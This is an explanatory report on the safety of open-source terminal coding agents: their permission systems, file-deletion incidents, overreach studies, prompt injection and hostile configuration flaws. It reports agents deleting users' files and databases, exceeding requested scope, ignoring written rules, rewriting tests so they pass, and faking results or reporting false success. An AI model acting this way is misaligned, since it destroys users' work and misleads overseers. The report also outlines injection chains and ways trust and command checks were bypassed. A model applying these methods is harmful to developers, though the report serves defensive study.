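# Safety and Governance of Open-Source Command-Line Coding Agents

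## What are open-source command-line coding agents, and what can they do on a user's machine?

A command-line coding agent is a program that a software developer runs in a terminal, the text window for typing commands, and instructs in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test". A large language model then chooses files to read, edits code, runs commands and reads the output, repeating these steps until the task is done or it gets stuck. Aider was one of the first such tools. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025, and Google released Gemini CLI that June.

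Many of these agents are open source, meaning that their developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. They also run on the user's own computer, usually with the user's access to files, passwords and networks, so a mistake by the model can do serious damage. Some of the companies behind the tools say that making the code open helps address this risk.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, July 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the permission rules, the stored records and the points where users can attach extensions. The study describes how eleven harnesses are built, based on their source code at fixed versions, but does not run them against one another or rank them. Anthropic does not publish the source code of its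 agent, Claude Code, so the study used a snapshot that had circulated after an exposure in March 2026. The current product may differ.

A harness can be as small as the research tool mini-SWE-agent, which needs roughly 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, a shell (the program that executes typed commands). Codex CLI, by contrast, had about 1.1 million lines of code in July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in the large harnesses has little to do with finishing the task and instead handles safety, the user interface, extensions and connections to other programs.

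### The loop

OpenAI has published its own account of how Codex CLI works. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request from the keyboard to the model and back. With the permission check that his simplified diagram leaves out, the cycle runs like this:

1. The user types a request. The harness adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which already holds general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, the contents of any instruction files, and the name of the current folder.
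2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, in most cases over the internet.
3. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for one action, such as reading a file or running a shell command.
4. The harness compares the tool call with its permission rules and the current approval mode (the setting for which actions need consent). It then lets the call through, stops to ask the user, or refuses.
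5. If the call goes through, the harness carries it out.
6. The harness appends the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2.

Aider is an exception. Its model writes edits as text, and the harness applies them, checks the code for errors and can run the tests. If something fails, the harness sends the errors back to the model for another attempt, up to three times by default.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on the computer. The harness or the operating system therefore has to enforce any rule that must hold whatever the model outputs. Putting the rule in the prompt only makes the model more likely to follow it.

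A one-sentence request can also lead to many tool calls. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. Gemini CLI caps a session at 100 rounds by default, while Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, has no cap, and OpenCode has none unless the user sets one.

Codex CLI runs commands on the user's machine, but whatever it reads in order to choose them goes to the company that runs the model. It does not rely on OpenAI's server to store the conversation, so each request resends the whole history, including the contents of files the agent opened twenty steps earlier. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter stand-in.

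### A worked example: "fix the failing test"

Suppose an automated test starts failing in a web application, and the developer opens Codex CLI in the project folder to ask for a fix.

Before the model receives anything, the harness reads its own settings from the developer's home folder and collects the project's instruction files. It then contacts the model service with a stored login or an API key (a password for programs). The first tool calls will probably list the files, search for the name of the test, and run the test to see the error. The model then requests the source file named in the error message, proposes an edit, and runs the test again.

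Fixing a failing test is often more complicated. If the test fails because a software package is missing, the obvious next step is to install it, which means contacting a public package registry and possibly running a stranger's installation script. If the test needs a database, the test code may load a password from a settings file and open a connection. These are all reasonable steps in fixing a test, even though the developer didn't explicitly ask for them.

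The test command warrants some caution because it runs whatever code the project's tests contain, including any the agent has just written. A user who approves "run the tests" approves all of that code, whether or not they have read it.

| | What the task probably needs | What else the user's account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The test, the code it checks, project settings, lists of required packages, instruction files, the harness's own settings and session log, temporary files that the tests write | Other projects, private documents, browser data, files of stored passwords, the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens |
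| Commands | File listing, text search, the test runner, a compiler or error checker, Git (the version-control program) to view changes | Package installers, deletion, database clients, cloud and deployment tools, publishing code to a shared repository, any other installed program |
| Credentials | The login or API key for the model service, perhaps a password for a test database | SSH keys for logging in to other computers, tokens for code-hosting sites, cloud keys, tokens for publishing packages |
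| Network connections | The model service, perhaps a package registry or a local test database | Any website, internal company servers, live databases, cloud accounts |

The right-hand column describes an agent with no restrictions. Permission rules and sandboxes (limits that the operating system or a container places on files, processes and network access) are meant to limit what an agent can do, but how far they do so varies a lot between tools. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI include sandboxes for all three major desktop operating systems, while Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in operating-system sandbox in Aider, OpenCode, Pi or Mistral Vibe.

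### Why commands run with the user's own rights

Operating systems grant access by user account. When a person starts a program, the system labels the process with that person's account, and any process the program starts normally inherits the label. When one of these processes tries to open a file, the system compares the label with the file's permissions. This check does not depend on whether a human typed the command or a language model produced it.

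A harness that runs a command without adding restrictions gives that command all of the user's permissions. Barbaste and colleagues describe Aider's method as direct local execution with no isolation, and report that Pi's built-in tools run unconditionally with the permissions of whoever started the program. Codex CLI has to add its own mechanisms to narrow those permissions.

The agent runs under the developer's own account by default because it needs the compilers, installed packages and Git setup that were in place when the test failed. A fresh account without these would be safer, but the agent would be much worse at fixing the test.

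An agent inherits the rights of the user account it runs under. Under an ordinary account, it cannot read another person's private files or change protected parts of the operating system unless the user could do so too or grants it administrator rights. These limits offer only partial protection on a developer's laptop, because the unpublished code, cloud keys and tokens for releasing software mostly belong to the ordinary account.

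### What instruction files, MCP servers, plugins and headless mode add

An instruction file is a text file, commonly named AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, that the harness copies into the prompt. It might name the test command or describe the project's coding style. Codex CLI joins the AGENTS.md files it finds between the top of the project and the current folder. Gemini CLI merges GEMINI.md files from the user's home folder, installed extensions and the project. Because many of these files arrive with the project, whoever wrote the project can add text to the prompt. This is one way to carry out prompt injection, which means planting text so that the model treats it as an instruction.

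The harness does not enforce what an instruction file contains. If the file forbids changes to a certain folder, the model will probably comply, but no code stops it if it doesn't. Readers can also mistake a tool's description for an enforced rule. According to its description, OpenCode's file-editing tool produces an error if the agent has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks whether it has.

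An MCP server is a separate program that offers extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. Eight of the eleven harnesses in the study support it. If the agent in the example were connected to a server for the company's bug tracker, it could look up the report behind the failing test and perhaps close it afterwards. The server may hold its own credentials, and the harness's protections may not cover it. Bolin explains that Codex CLI's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". A server can also change the list of tools it offers during a session.

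Plugins and skills are installable packages. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens when a task calls for it. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills. Plugins can also change how the harness itself behaves. Pi's extensions, for example, are code modules loaded at runtime that can block a tool call, alter its details, or rewrite text before it reaches the model. An extension can therefore add a safeguard, but its code also runs inside the program that is supposed to enforce the rules. Packages can also lead to further installations. For example, Codex CLI can install the MCP servers that a skill lists as requirements, with or without prompting the user.

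Headless mode means running the agent from a script or a build server, with nobody at the keyboard. *Gemini CLI*, Google's launch announcement (Mullen and Salva, 2025), listed this among the tool's main uses. Since nobody is there to approve actions, each harness needs another way to decide whether to run them. OpenCode rejects every action that would have needed approval, while Gemini CLI offers a mode, intended for scripts, that approves everything. Approving everything is riskier on a build server than on a laptop if the server also holds the keys for publishing the software.

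### The main tools

The table is current as of mid-2026. Both licences listed are permissive, which means anyone may use, modify and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, provided they keep the required notices.

| Tool | Developer | Licence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache-2.0 | Active |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache-2.0 | Code public and still receiving releases; consumer service ended June 2026 |
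| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Apache-2.0 | Active |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | Active |
| Goose | Agentic AI Foundation, originally Block | Apache-2.0 | Active |
| OpenHands | OpenHands, formerly All Hands AI | MIT | Active |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and community | Apache-2.0 | Maintenance only; last stable release February 2026 |
| Pi | Earendil | MIT | Active |
| Claude Code (for comparison) | Anthropic | Proprietary | Active |

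The licences allow copying and modification, so Alibaba could build its own agent, Qwen Code, by adapting a copy of Gemini CLI to its own models.

### What "open source" covers

The open-source licence covers the harness, not the model. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI under Apache-2.0, but the model runs on OpenAI's servers, where users cannot inspect or change it. Users normally sign in with a ChatGPT account, though they can supply an API key instead. Gemini CLI is divided in the same way, so Google was able to withdraw its service from consumer accounts while the code stayed public.

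When Google launched Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, it argued that openness helps security. Mullen and Salva wrote that because the tool is fully open source, developers can inspect the code and "verify its security implications". They also expected a worldwide community to report bugs and keep improving the tool's security practices. Only the later record of reports and fixes can confirm that prediction, but the claim about inspecting the code can be assessed by looking at how the tools are built.

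Someone who reads a harness's code can learn which commands run without consent, which files the program loads at startup, where it keeps its session logs, and what it sends over the network. This inspection is not enough to verify what the agent will do, because the model picks the actions and the code doesn't show which ones it will request.

Codex CLI users cannot read all of the model's input and output, even if they record every byte that passes through the program. OpenAI's server adds a system message, the highest-priority text in the prompt, and controls its content. Some of the model's reasoning and part of the material that replaces the conversation after compaction come back encrypted, and only OpenAI can decrypt them.

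In January 2026, Bolin described the instructions for each model as files in the public repository that shipped with Codex CLI. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July, Codex CLI was taking them from a catalogue that it refreshes from a remote server, with a bundled copy as a fallback. Users can still read the instructions with some effort, because the text passes through their machines. But OpenAI can now change the agent's behaviour without releasing a new version that people could inspect.

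Users can switch from a vendor's model service to another one or run a model themselves. Codex CLI accepts the address of any server that follows the same interface, and OpenCode, OpenHands, Aider and Pi work with models from many companies. Someone with a powerful enough computer can also run a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are free to download, so that source files no longer go to another company. However, a developer can't read these weights like code, and can learn very little from inspecting billions of them about what the model will do with a failing test.

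Even the code that users can inspect is long. Codex CLI grew from about 621,000 lines to 1.12 million between April and July 2026. Barbaste and colleagues, who had set out to audit the code, got the format of its permission rules wrong in the April edition of their study and corrected it three months later. A developer who skims the repository before installing the tool is unlikely to do better.

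## What damage can an agent do when nobody is attacking it?

An agent with a developer's access rights can destroy that developer's work by mistake, often by deleting or overwriting a file the user wanted. Overwriting can be harder to notice because a file with the right name is still there, perhaps with a few lines of placeholder code in place of the original code.

An agent can also do damage through Git. A commit records a version of the project, and a push uploads commits to a shared repository, where colleagues or an automatic deployment system may pick them up. If an agent pushes unfinished work to the main branch, it changes code that other people rely on. An agent can also discard changes that the user hasn't committed, which Git usually can't restore because it has no copy of them.

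An agent can also cause harm outside its task, such as damaging a settings file in the user's home folder while working on one project. Even when something has gone wrong, the agent may say in its closing message that everything went well.

### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code. He asked Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells what followed, based on Gupta's own post-mortem:

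1. The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename a folder it was running inside. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, so the folder did not exist.
3. The agent carried on as if the folder were there and began moving files into it.
4. When the destination folder does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. The first file therefore took the missing folder's name.
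5. The next file took the same name and replaced the first. This went on until only the last file was left.
6. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. It looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, then announced that it had lost his data.

The agent moved the files without checking that the folder existed, and Gupta's analysis blames this missing check for the loss. The failed command did no damage by itself, and the moves would have been fine if the folder had existed. The model learns about the disk only from the results of its tool calls. If a result doesn't make a failure obvious, or the model overlooks it, every later step relies on a mistaken account of what is on the disk. Listing the parent folder once would have exposed the problem, and a move command set to refuse overwriting would have stopped the loss at the second file.

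The evidence for this sequence comes from the user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the session, and it presents the loss as something he reported. Slashdot, summarising a Mashable article, quotes the agent's explanation that the folder command "likely failed silently", which is the model's reconstruction after the event. Google had not answered Mashable's questions when the article came out.

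### What 290 public reports contain

Gupta's report is one of many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

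Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28, while eight other tools share the remaining 35. The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

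The impact figures combine incidents and exploits, so almost a quarter of the 207 cases concern attacks rather than accidents. Unwanted writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or credentials.

Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse, often through Git. People who restore a file quickly are probably less likely to write about it, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

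In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised. In the other 11% it gave a false account. One agent claimed to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none, another produced fake test results, and a third made up recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though intent is hard to establish from a public report. Either way, users cannot rely on the agent's summary as evidence of what it did. Most users noticed the harm at once, but about one in ten found out only later.

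These reports cannot show how often agents destroy files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well during the same two years. They also leave out harm that nobody noticed. They cannot be used to rank the tools either, since Claude Code has three times as many reports as Gemini but may have had more users, or users more inclined to file an issue. The collection does establish that these failures happen in many different tools, and it shows what they look like. It also led its compilers to propose a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

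### Three causes, and what could stop each

In the catalogue, the model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's approval to 105, with many reports counted more than once. But to choose a safeguard, it helps to know how the model arrived at the harmful action. It may have made a false assumption about the machine, interpreted the request too broadly, or failed to follow an instruction.

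Like Gupta's case, a cluster of deletions in July 2026 involved a wrong belief. Several Codex users reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted files it should have left alone. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave the company's explanation in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. To set up a temporary folder, the model tried to redefine HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's home folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

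The investor Matt Shumer was among those affected. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had asked for a cleanup, but a second agent meant to review the work got the location wrong and deleted most of his home folder before he stopped it.

Better checks can catch a wrong belief. For example, the harness can show the full path before a deletion or always refuse to delete a home folder. A sandbox can limit the damage when the checks fail. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" happened when full access was enabled and both the sandbox and the automated reviewer, a second model that judges risky actions, were off. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no reported deletion happened with the sandbox on. OpenAI's wording allows for exceptions, and a survey of public complaints is unlikely to provide the evidence needed to rule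 them out.

OpenAI promised to change the wording of the instructions sent to the model, encourage users more to pick safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). The new wording may make the mistake less frequent, but only the other two changes can help when the model makes it again. Sottiaux said such deletions happen "extremely rarely" but gave no figure.

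A model can have correct information about the machine and still do more than the task requires. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 reports to a scope that was too wide, including one in which the user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the whole home folder. In July 2026 the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live one that a business runs on. According to Vaughan, GPT-5.6 had run "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for.

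Checking that a command succeeded doesn't help here, because the command worked as intended. Users can state the limits of the task in the request. The harness can require the user's approval before an agent accesses anything outside the project, and a sandbox can make the rest of the disk read-only. For databases, the most dependable protection is to give the agent a password that works only on a test copy.

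In 56 of the reports, the agent failed to follow an instruction. The best-known case involves a proprietary product, Replit's coding agent, which wiped a customer's database in July 2025. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent's later output, which included the written rule it had broken: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Hackaday reported that everything was lost, but WinBuzzer says the customer eventually got the data back.

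In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was available to it. In 28, compaction had removed the instruction from the conversation; some reports count under both. If an instruction must hold, the user can turn it into a permission rule that the harness enforces. If compaction removed the instruction, the harness can put it back into the prompt. A model that is better at following instructions would not fix this second problem, because the instruction is no longer in its context.

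Training can reduce all three kinds of mistake. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety report from February 2026, lists avoiding actions that destroy data as one aim of the model's safety training. A later model made the July deletions, so OpenAI's safety training had not eliminated the problem.

The model's most common specific failure, with 76 reports, was pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting files when asked to archive them. In some of these reports, the agent changed what a test checks for instead of repairing the code. A developer who asks the agent to fix a failing test could therefore get a passing test and a broken application. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this because the agent is allowed to edit the test, and a backup wouldn't help because nothing is missing, so somebody has to read the changes.

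### How often agents exceed a request in tests

Measuring how often agents overstep requires controlled trials, and few exist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only one paper that measures unrequested actions on harmless tasks. That paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four harnesses on 500 scenarios, in about 7,500 runs.

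In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is a backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the example shown in the paper, three of the four agents deleted the backup. An ordinary benchmark would still have counted those three runs as successes, because the rubbish was gone.

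Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed rules that each detect a particular out-of-scope action. The researchers first tested every scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour, and kept it only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. During the runs with real agents, they logged shell commands, recorded the agent's use of its built-in tools, and compared the files before and after. They disabled the approval gate, so the results describe what an agent does when the user isn't there to stop it.

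The table shows the share of runs that triggered at least one trap, for the three models tested in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

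The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands's practice of asking before it continues. This explanation is plausible, and asking did not lower the completion rate, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. But the four harnesses also differ in their built-in prompts and tools, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from asking. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were also tested with other companies' models, so their results may not match what most users of those tools experience.

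A separate experiment tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may touch. The researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, each with and without a paragraph stating the authorised scope. Removing the paragraph raised the share of scenarios in which the agent overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. They concluded that the agents were following the stated list and were much worse at working out the limits for themselves. The benefit may be modest in general. With GLM-4.6 on the larger set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the limits is still worth doing because it takes only a sentence.

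The published rates are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the scoring rules had missed no violations, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which is also among the types that most often set off traps.

The rates also depend on the test scenarios, all of which Qu and colleagues built to contain something an overeager agent might damage. Many ordinary tasks contain nothing like that, so the average rate of 10.8% across all the combinations they tested is not the chance that a given working session ends in harm.

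## How can the material an agent reads turn it against its user?

A coding agent reads project files, web pages, bug reports and the output of other programs, much of it written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in this material that leads the model to request a harmful tool call. An attacker can also plant settings that the harness applies without involving the model. Both attacks let the attacker use the developer's access rights, but they require different defences.

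### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form, and a poorly written program includes it in its own query. The standard fix is to send the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

A language model processes the whole prompt as a single sequence, so it has no separate channel for input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt.

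Labels in the prompt mark the role of each part, such as user message or tool output, and the model is supposed to give tool output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributes successful attacks to the model losing track of these roles, so that it treats text from a web page as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. The paper also cites 2025 work in which human testers, and automated attacks that adapt to the model, succeeded in close to 100% of cases against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

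*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a model that always told instructions apart from data could go wrong, because false data can end up in the details of a tool call. If a project's setup notes list a malicious package as a requirement, the agent may take the notes as accurate and install it.

### From planted text to a tool call

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and an attacker has written part of what the agent will read.

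1. The attacker puts a passage in a project file that the agent is likely to open.
2. The model requests the file, which is a reasonable step, and the harness reads it.
3. The harness appends the contents to the prompt, including the passage.
4. The model takes the passage as part of its task and requests an action that serves the attacker, such as sending a file of passwords to an outside address.
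5. The harness checks this tool call like any other. The call doesn't show whose idea it was. If the permission rules or the user let it through, it runs with the user's rights.

Other sources lead to the same result. A web page enters the prompt when the agent looks up an error message, and an issue (a bug report or request on a code-hosting site) enters when it reads about the fault. Even an MCP server run by an honest company can return hostile text, because the bug tracker behind it stores whatever strangers have typed. The harness loads instruction files at startup, without a tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also lists Git histories and pull requests (changes that outsiders propose to a project).

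### How often planted text works

Attack success rates vary a lot with the task and the harness. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted attacks in project files and gave agents ordinary development tasks. The table shows the results when the user asked the agent to set up the project's environment and the attack was in a configuration file.

| Harness and model | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
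|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% |

Each figure seems to rest on only about 40 runs, so small gaps mean little. But in another task, with the attack in a test file, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 51.3% of runs inside Codex and 11.8% inside OpenCode. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Codex warned the user in only 10.3% of those runs.

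*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports similar rates from 30 cases with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code, a difference of about two cases. Claude Code also completed noticeably less of the legitimate work.

Researchers wrote those attacks themselves. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) instead replayed 43 attacks that people had planted on the code-hosting site GitHub, testing them against five models with mock tools. Four models resisted, while the fifth, a small and fast one, complied in about one case in five. In a replay of an issue from OpenAI's Codex repository, it contacted the attacker's address and printed the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and tokens.

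The attacks now in circulation therefore look weaker than the ones researchers can build. However, a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, and models of that kind were the ones that failed. Each attack was tried only once on each model, so the rates are rough.

### Hostile configuration

A project can also contain settings for the harness. They may name an MCP server to start, an extension to load, or a hook, which is a command the harness runs at a fixed point such as the start of a session. The harness's ordinary program code acts on these settings. Training the model better gives no protection against them, because they may never reach the model.

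Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed that, in projects the user had marked as trusted, the project's settings could make Codex and Claude Code run an attacker's code before the developer typed a request. Codex started an MCP server named in the settings as soon as the project opened, and that server could be any program the attacker had included. Claude Code ran Git at startup, and the settings could replace the user's Git program with another.

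Some Git settings specify commands for Git to run. In October, GitLab (2026) described a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent with a desktop Git client. The client disabled several of the dangerous settings but left one active, a gap noted in a comment in its code. As a result, a user could trigger an attacker's command just by viewing the changes to a file. The maintainers had released a fix on 30 September.

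That attack needs a settings file that ordinary cloning (downloading a repository through Git) doesn't copy, so the victim has to receive the project another way, for example as an archive. However, GitLab points out that an agent already misled by prompt injection could write the file itself. GitLab also reports the same class of flaw in several other widely used agents, but is withholding the details until their developers have fixed it.

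### Workspace trust and the order of loading

Workspace trust is the main defence against hostile configuration. Gemini CLI scans a new folder and lists its commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills, and any settings that would override the user's own. It then asks whether to trust the folder. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, if the user declines, the harness ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before running any tool. As of August 2026, Google's documentation described the feature as off by default, so users had to find it and switch it on.

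The harness has to ask whether the user trusts a folder before it loads anything that can run code. If a hostile setting has already started a program, declining to trust the folder won't undo what the program did. Before version 0.79.0, Pi loaded a project's extensions without asking, according to Corgea's *Pi Agent*. Pi now asks first, but it still reads one project setting, the location of its session folder, before the user decides.

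Since version 0.129.0, Codex has had a second check for hooks. It computes a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. The fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook calls, and MCP servers don't go through this review, which is why Datadog's attack worked.

Answering yes to the trust question also enables many project settings at once. Developers have a reason to agree, since they usually want the agent to work normally, and few will inspect every setting first. Datadog advises them to treat the decision like running the project's setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials.

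Declining trust may not keep hostile text out of the prompt. Pi loads AGENTS.md whether or not the user grants trust, unless the user separately turns such files off. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md only if the user grants trust, but the agent can still encounter planted text in the source files it opens later.

### Build servers and the Gemini CLI flaw of April 2026

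Many projects run agents on build servers to sort new issues or review pull requests. On a public project, anyone can submit either, so an attacker can choose what the agent reads and when. Nobody is there to decline a trust prompt or notice a strange command. The server often holds tokens for changing the code or publishing releases, so a successful attack could reach everyone who installs the software. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, the security company Aikido found that AI coding tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others regularly bring untrusted text into these workflows.

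A headless run cannot display a trust dialog, so until April 2026 Gemini CLI automatically trusted the current folder and loaded its settings and environment variables. If the folder held a stranger's pull request, those settings could run the stranger's commands on the server.

Google published advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Novee Security, one of two companies whose researchers reported the problem, the commands ran on the host before the agent's sandbox had started (The Hacker News, 2026). A user who had carefully set up the sandbox would still have been exposed.

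OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a second fault. In the approval mode that accepts every action, Gemini CLI ignored the user's detailed list of permitted shell commands. A user who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed them all, which a prompt injection could exploit.

| Software | Affected versions | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
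| Gemini CLI, stable releases | All before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI, preview release | 0.40.0-preview.2 | 0.40.0-preview.3 |
| Google's GitHub Action for running Gemini CLI | All before 0.1.22 | 0.1.22 |

The repaired versions require explicit trust before a headless run loads the project's configuration, and they apply the list of permitted commands even when the approval mode accepts everything. Google warned that these changes could break existing workflows. Its GitHub Action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, but a workflow that specifies an older version keeps the flaw until someone updates the version number.

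The fix leaves whoever runs the workflow to decide whether to trust the folder, which they declare by setting a single environment variable. Google tells people who process strangers' contributions to restrict the workflow before setting the variable. Someone who sets it just to get a broken workflow running again restores the automatic trust that caused the problem.

### Novee's findings at three companies

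In August 2026, Novee researcher Elad Meged presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless customer. In all three, one component marked material as safe, and a later component relied on that mark but gave the material more power than the first check had allowed for.

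Anthropic's workflow relied on its command checks to recognise every dangerous input. Meged got past them, and after each repair he found another way to attack the workflow, three in total. Google's harness relied on removing secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read the secrets from the program that had launched them. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in a shared folder. The first run could leave an AGENTS.md file that the second, which had more permissions, would treat as trusted. OpenAI has since put the two runs in separate jobs.

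News reports apply the 10.0 score to the way Gemini CLI exposed secrets. Google's advisory, the better source for what the score covers, describes only the automatic trust and the ignored command list.

Witts reports that the companies have patched all the flaws, but OpenAI's change applied to its own workflow. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. That count doesn't show how many projects attackers have compromised.

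### What marking, scanning and narrow tokens achieve

Some harnesses label outside text before the model sees it. OpenHands wraps material from the repository in markers that label it untrusted. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, does the same with tool results. It also neutralizes imitation markers, which an attacker could use to make planted text appear to be outside the untrusted section. Barbaste and colleagues found these measures in the code but did not test how well they work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, because they work only if the model follows them.

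Hermes also scans instruction files for patterns typical of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds one. It runs similar scans on MCP tool descriptions, newly installed skills and anything the agent saves to its long-term memory. These scans can catch familiar wording, but an attacker can rephrase.

The replay of the 43 GitHub attacks offers some evidence for a simpler filter that removes hidden comments. GitHub does not display these comments on the page, but agents still receive them. Removing them stopped every attack that had succeeded without the filter. However, the filter also deletes all legitimate instructions that maintainers have hidden in the same way, and attackers could respond by using visible text.

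Narrow tokens limit the damage after an injection succeeds. If an issue-sorting agent's token can only read issues, a hijacked model can't use it to push code, because the code-hosting site enforces the limit. But an unofficial copy of Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* warns that some reduced permissions are still dangerous, and recommends that a maintainer start each review by hand.

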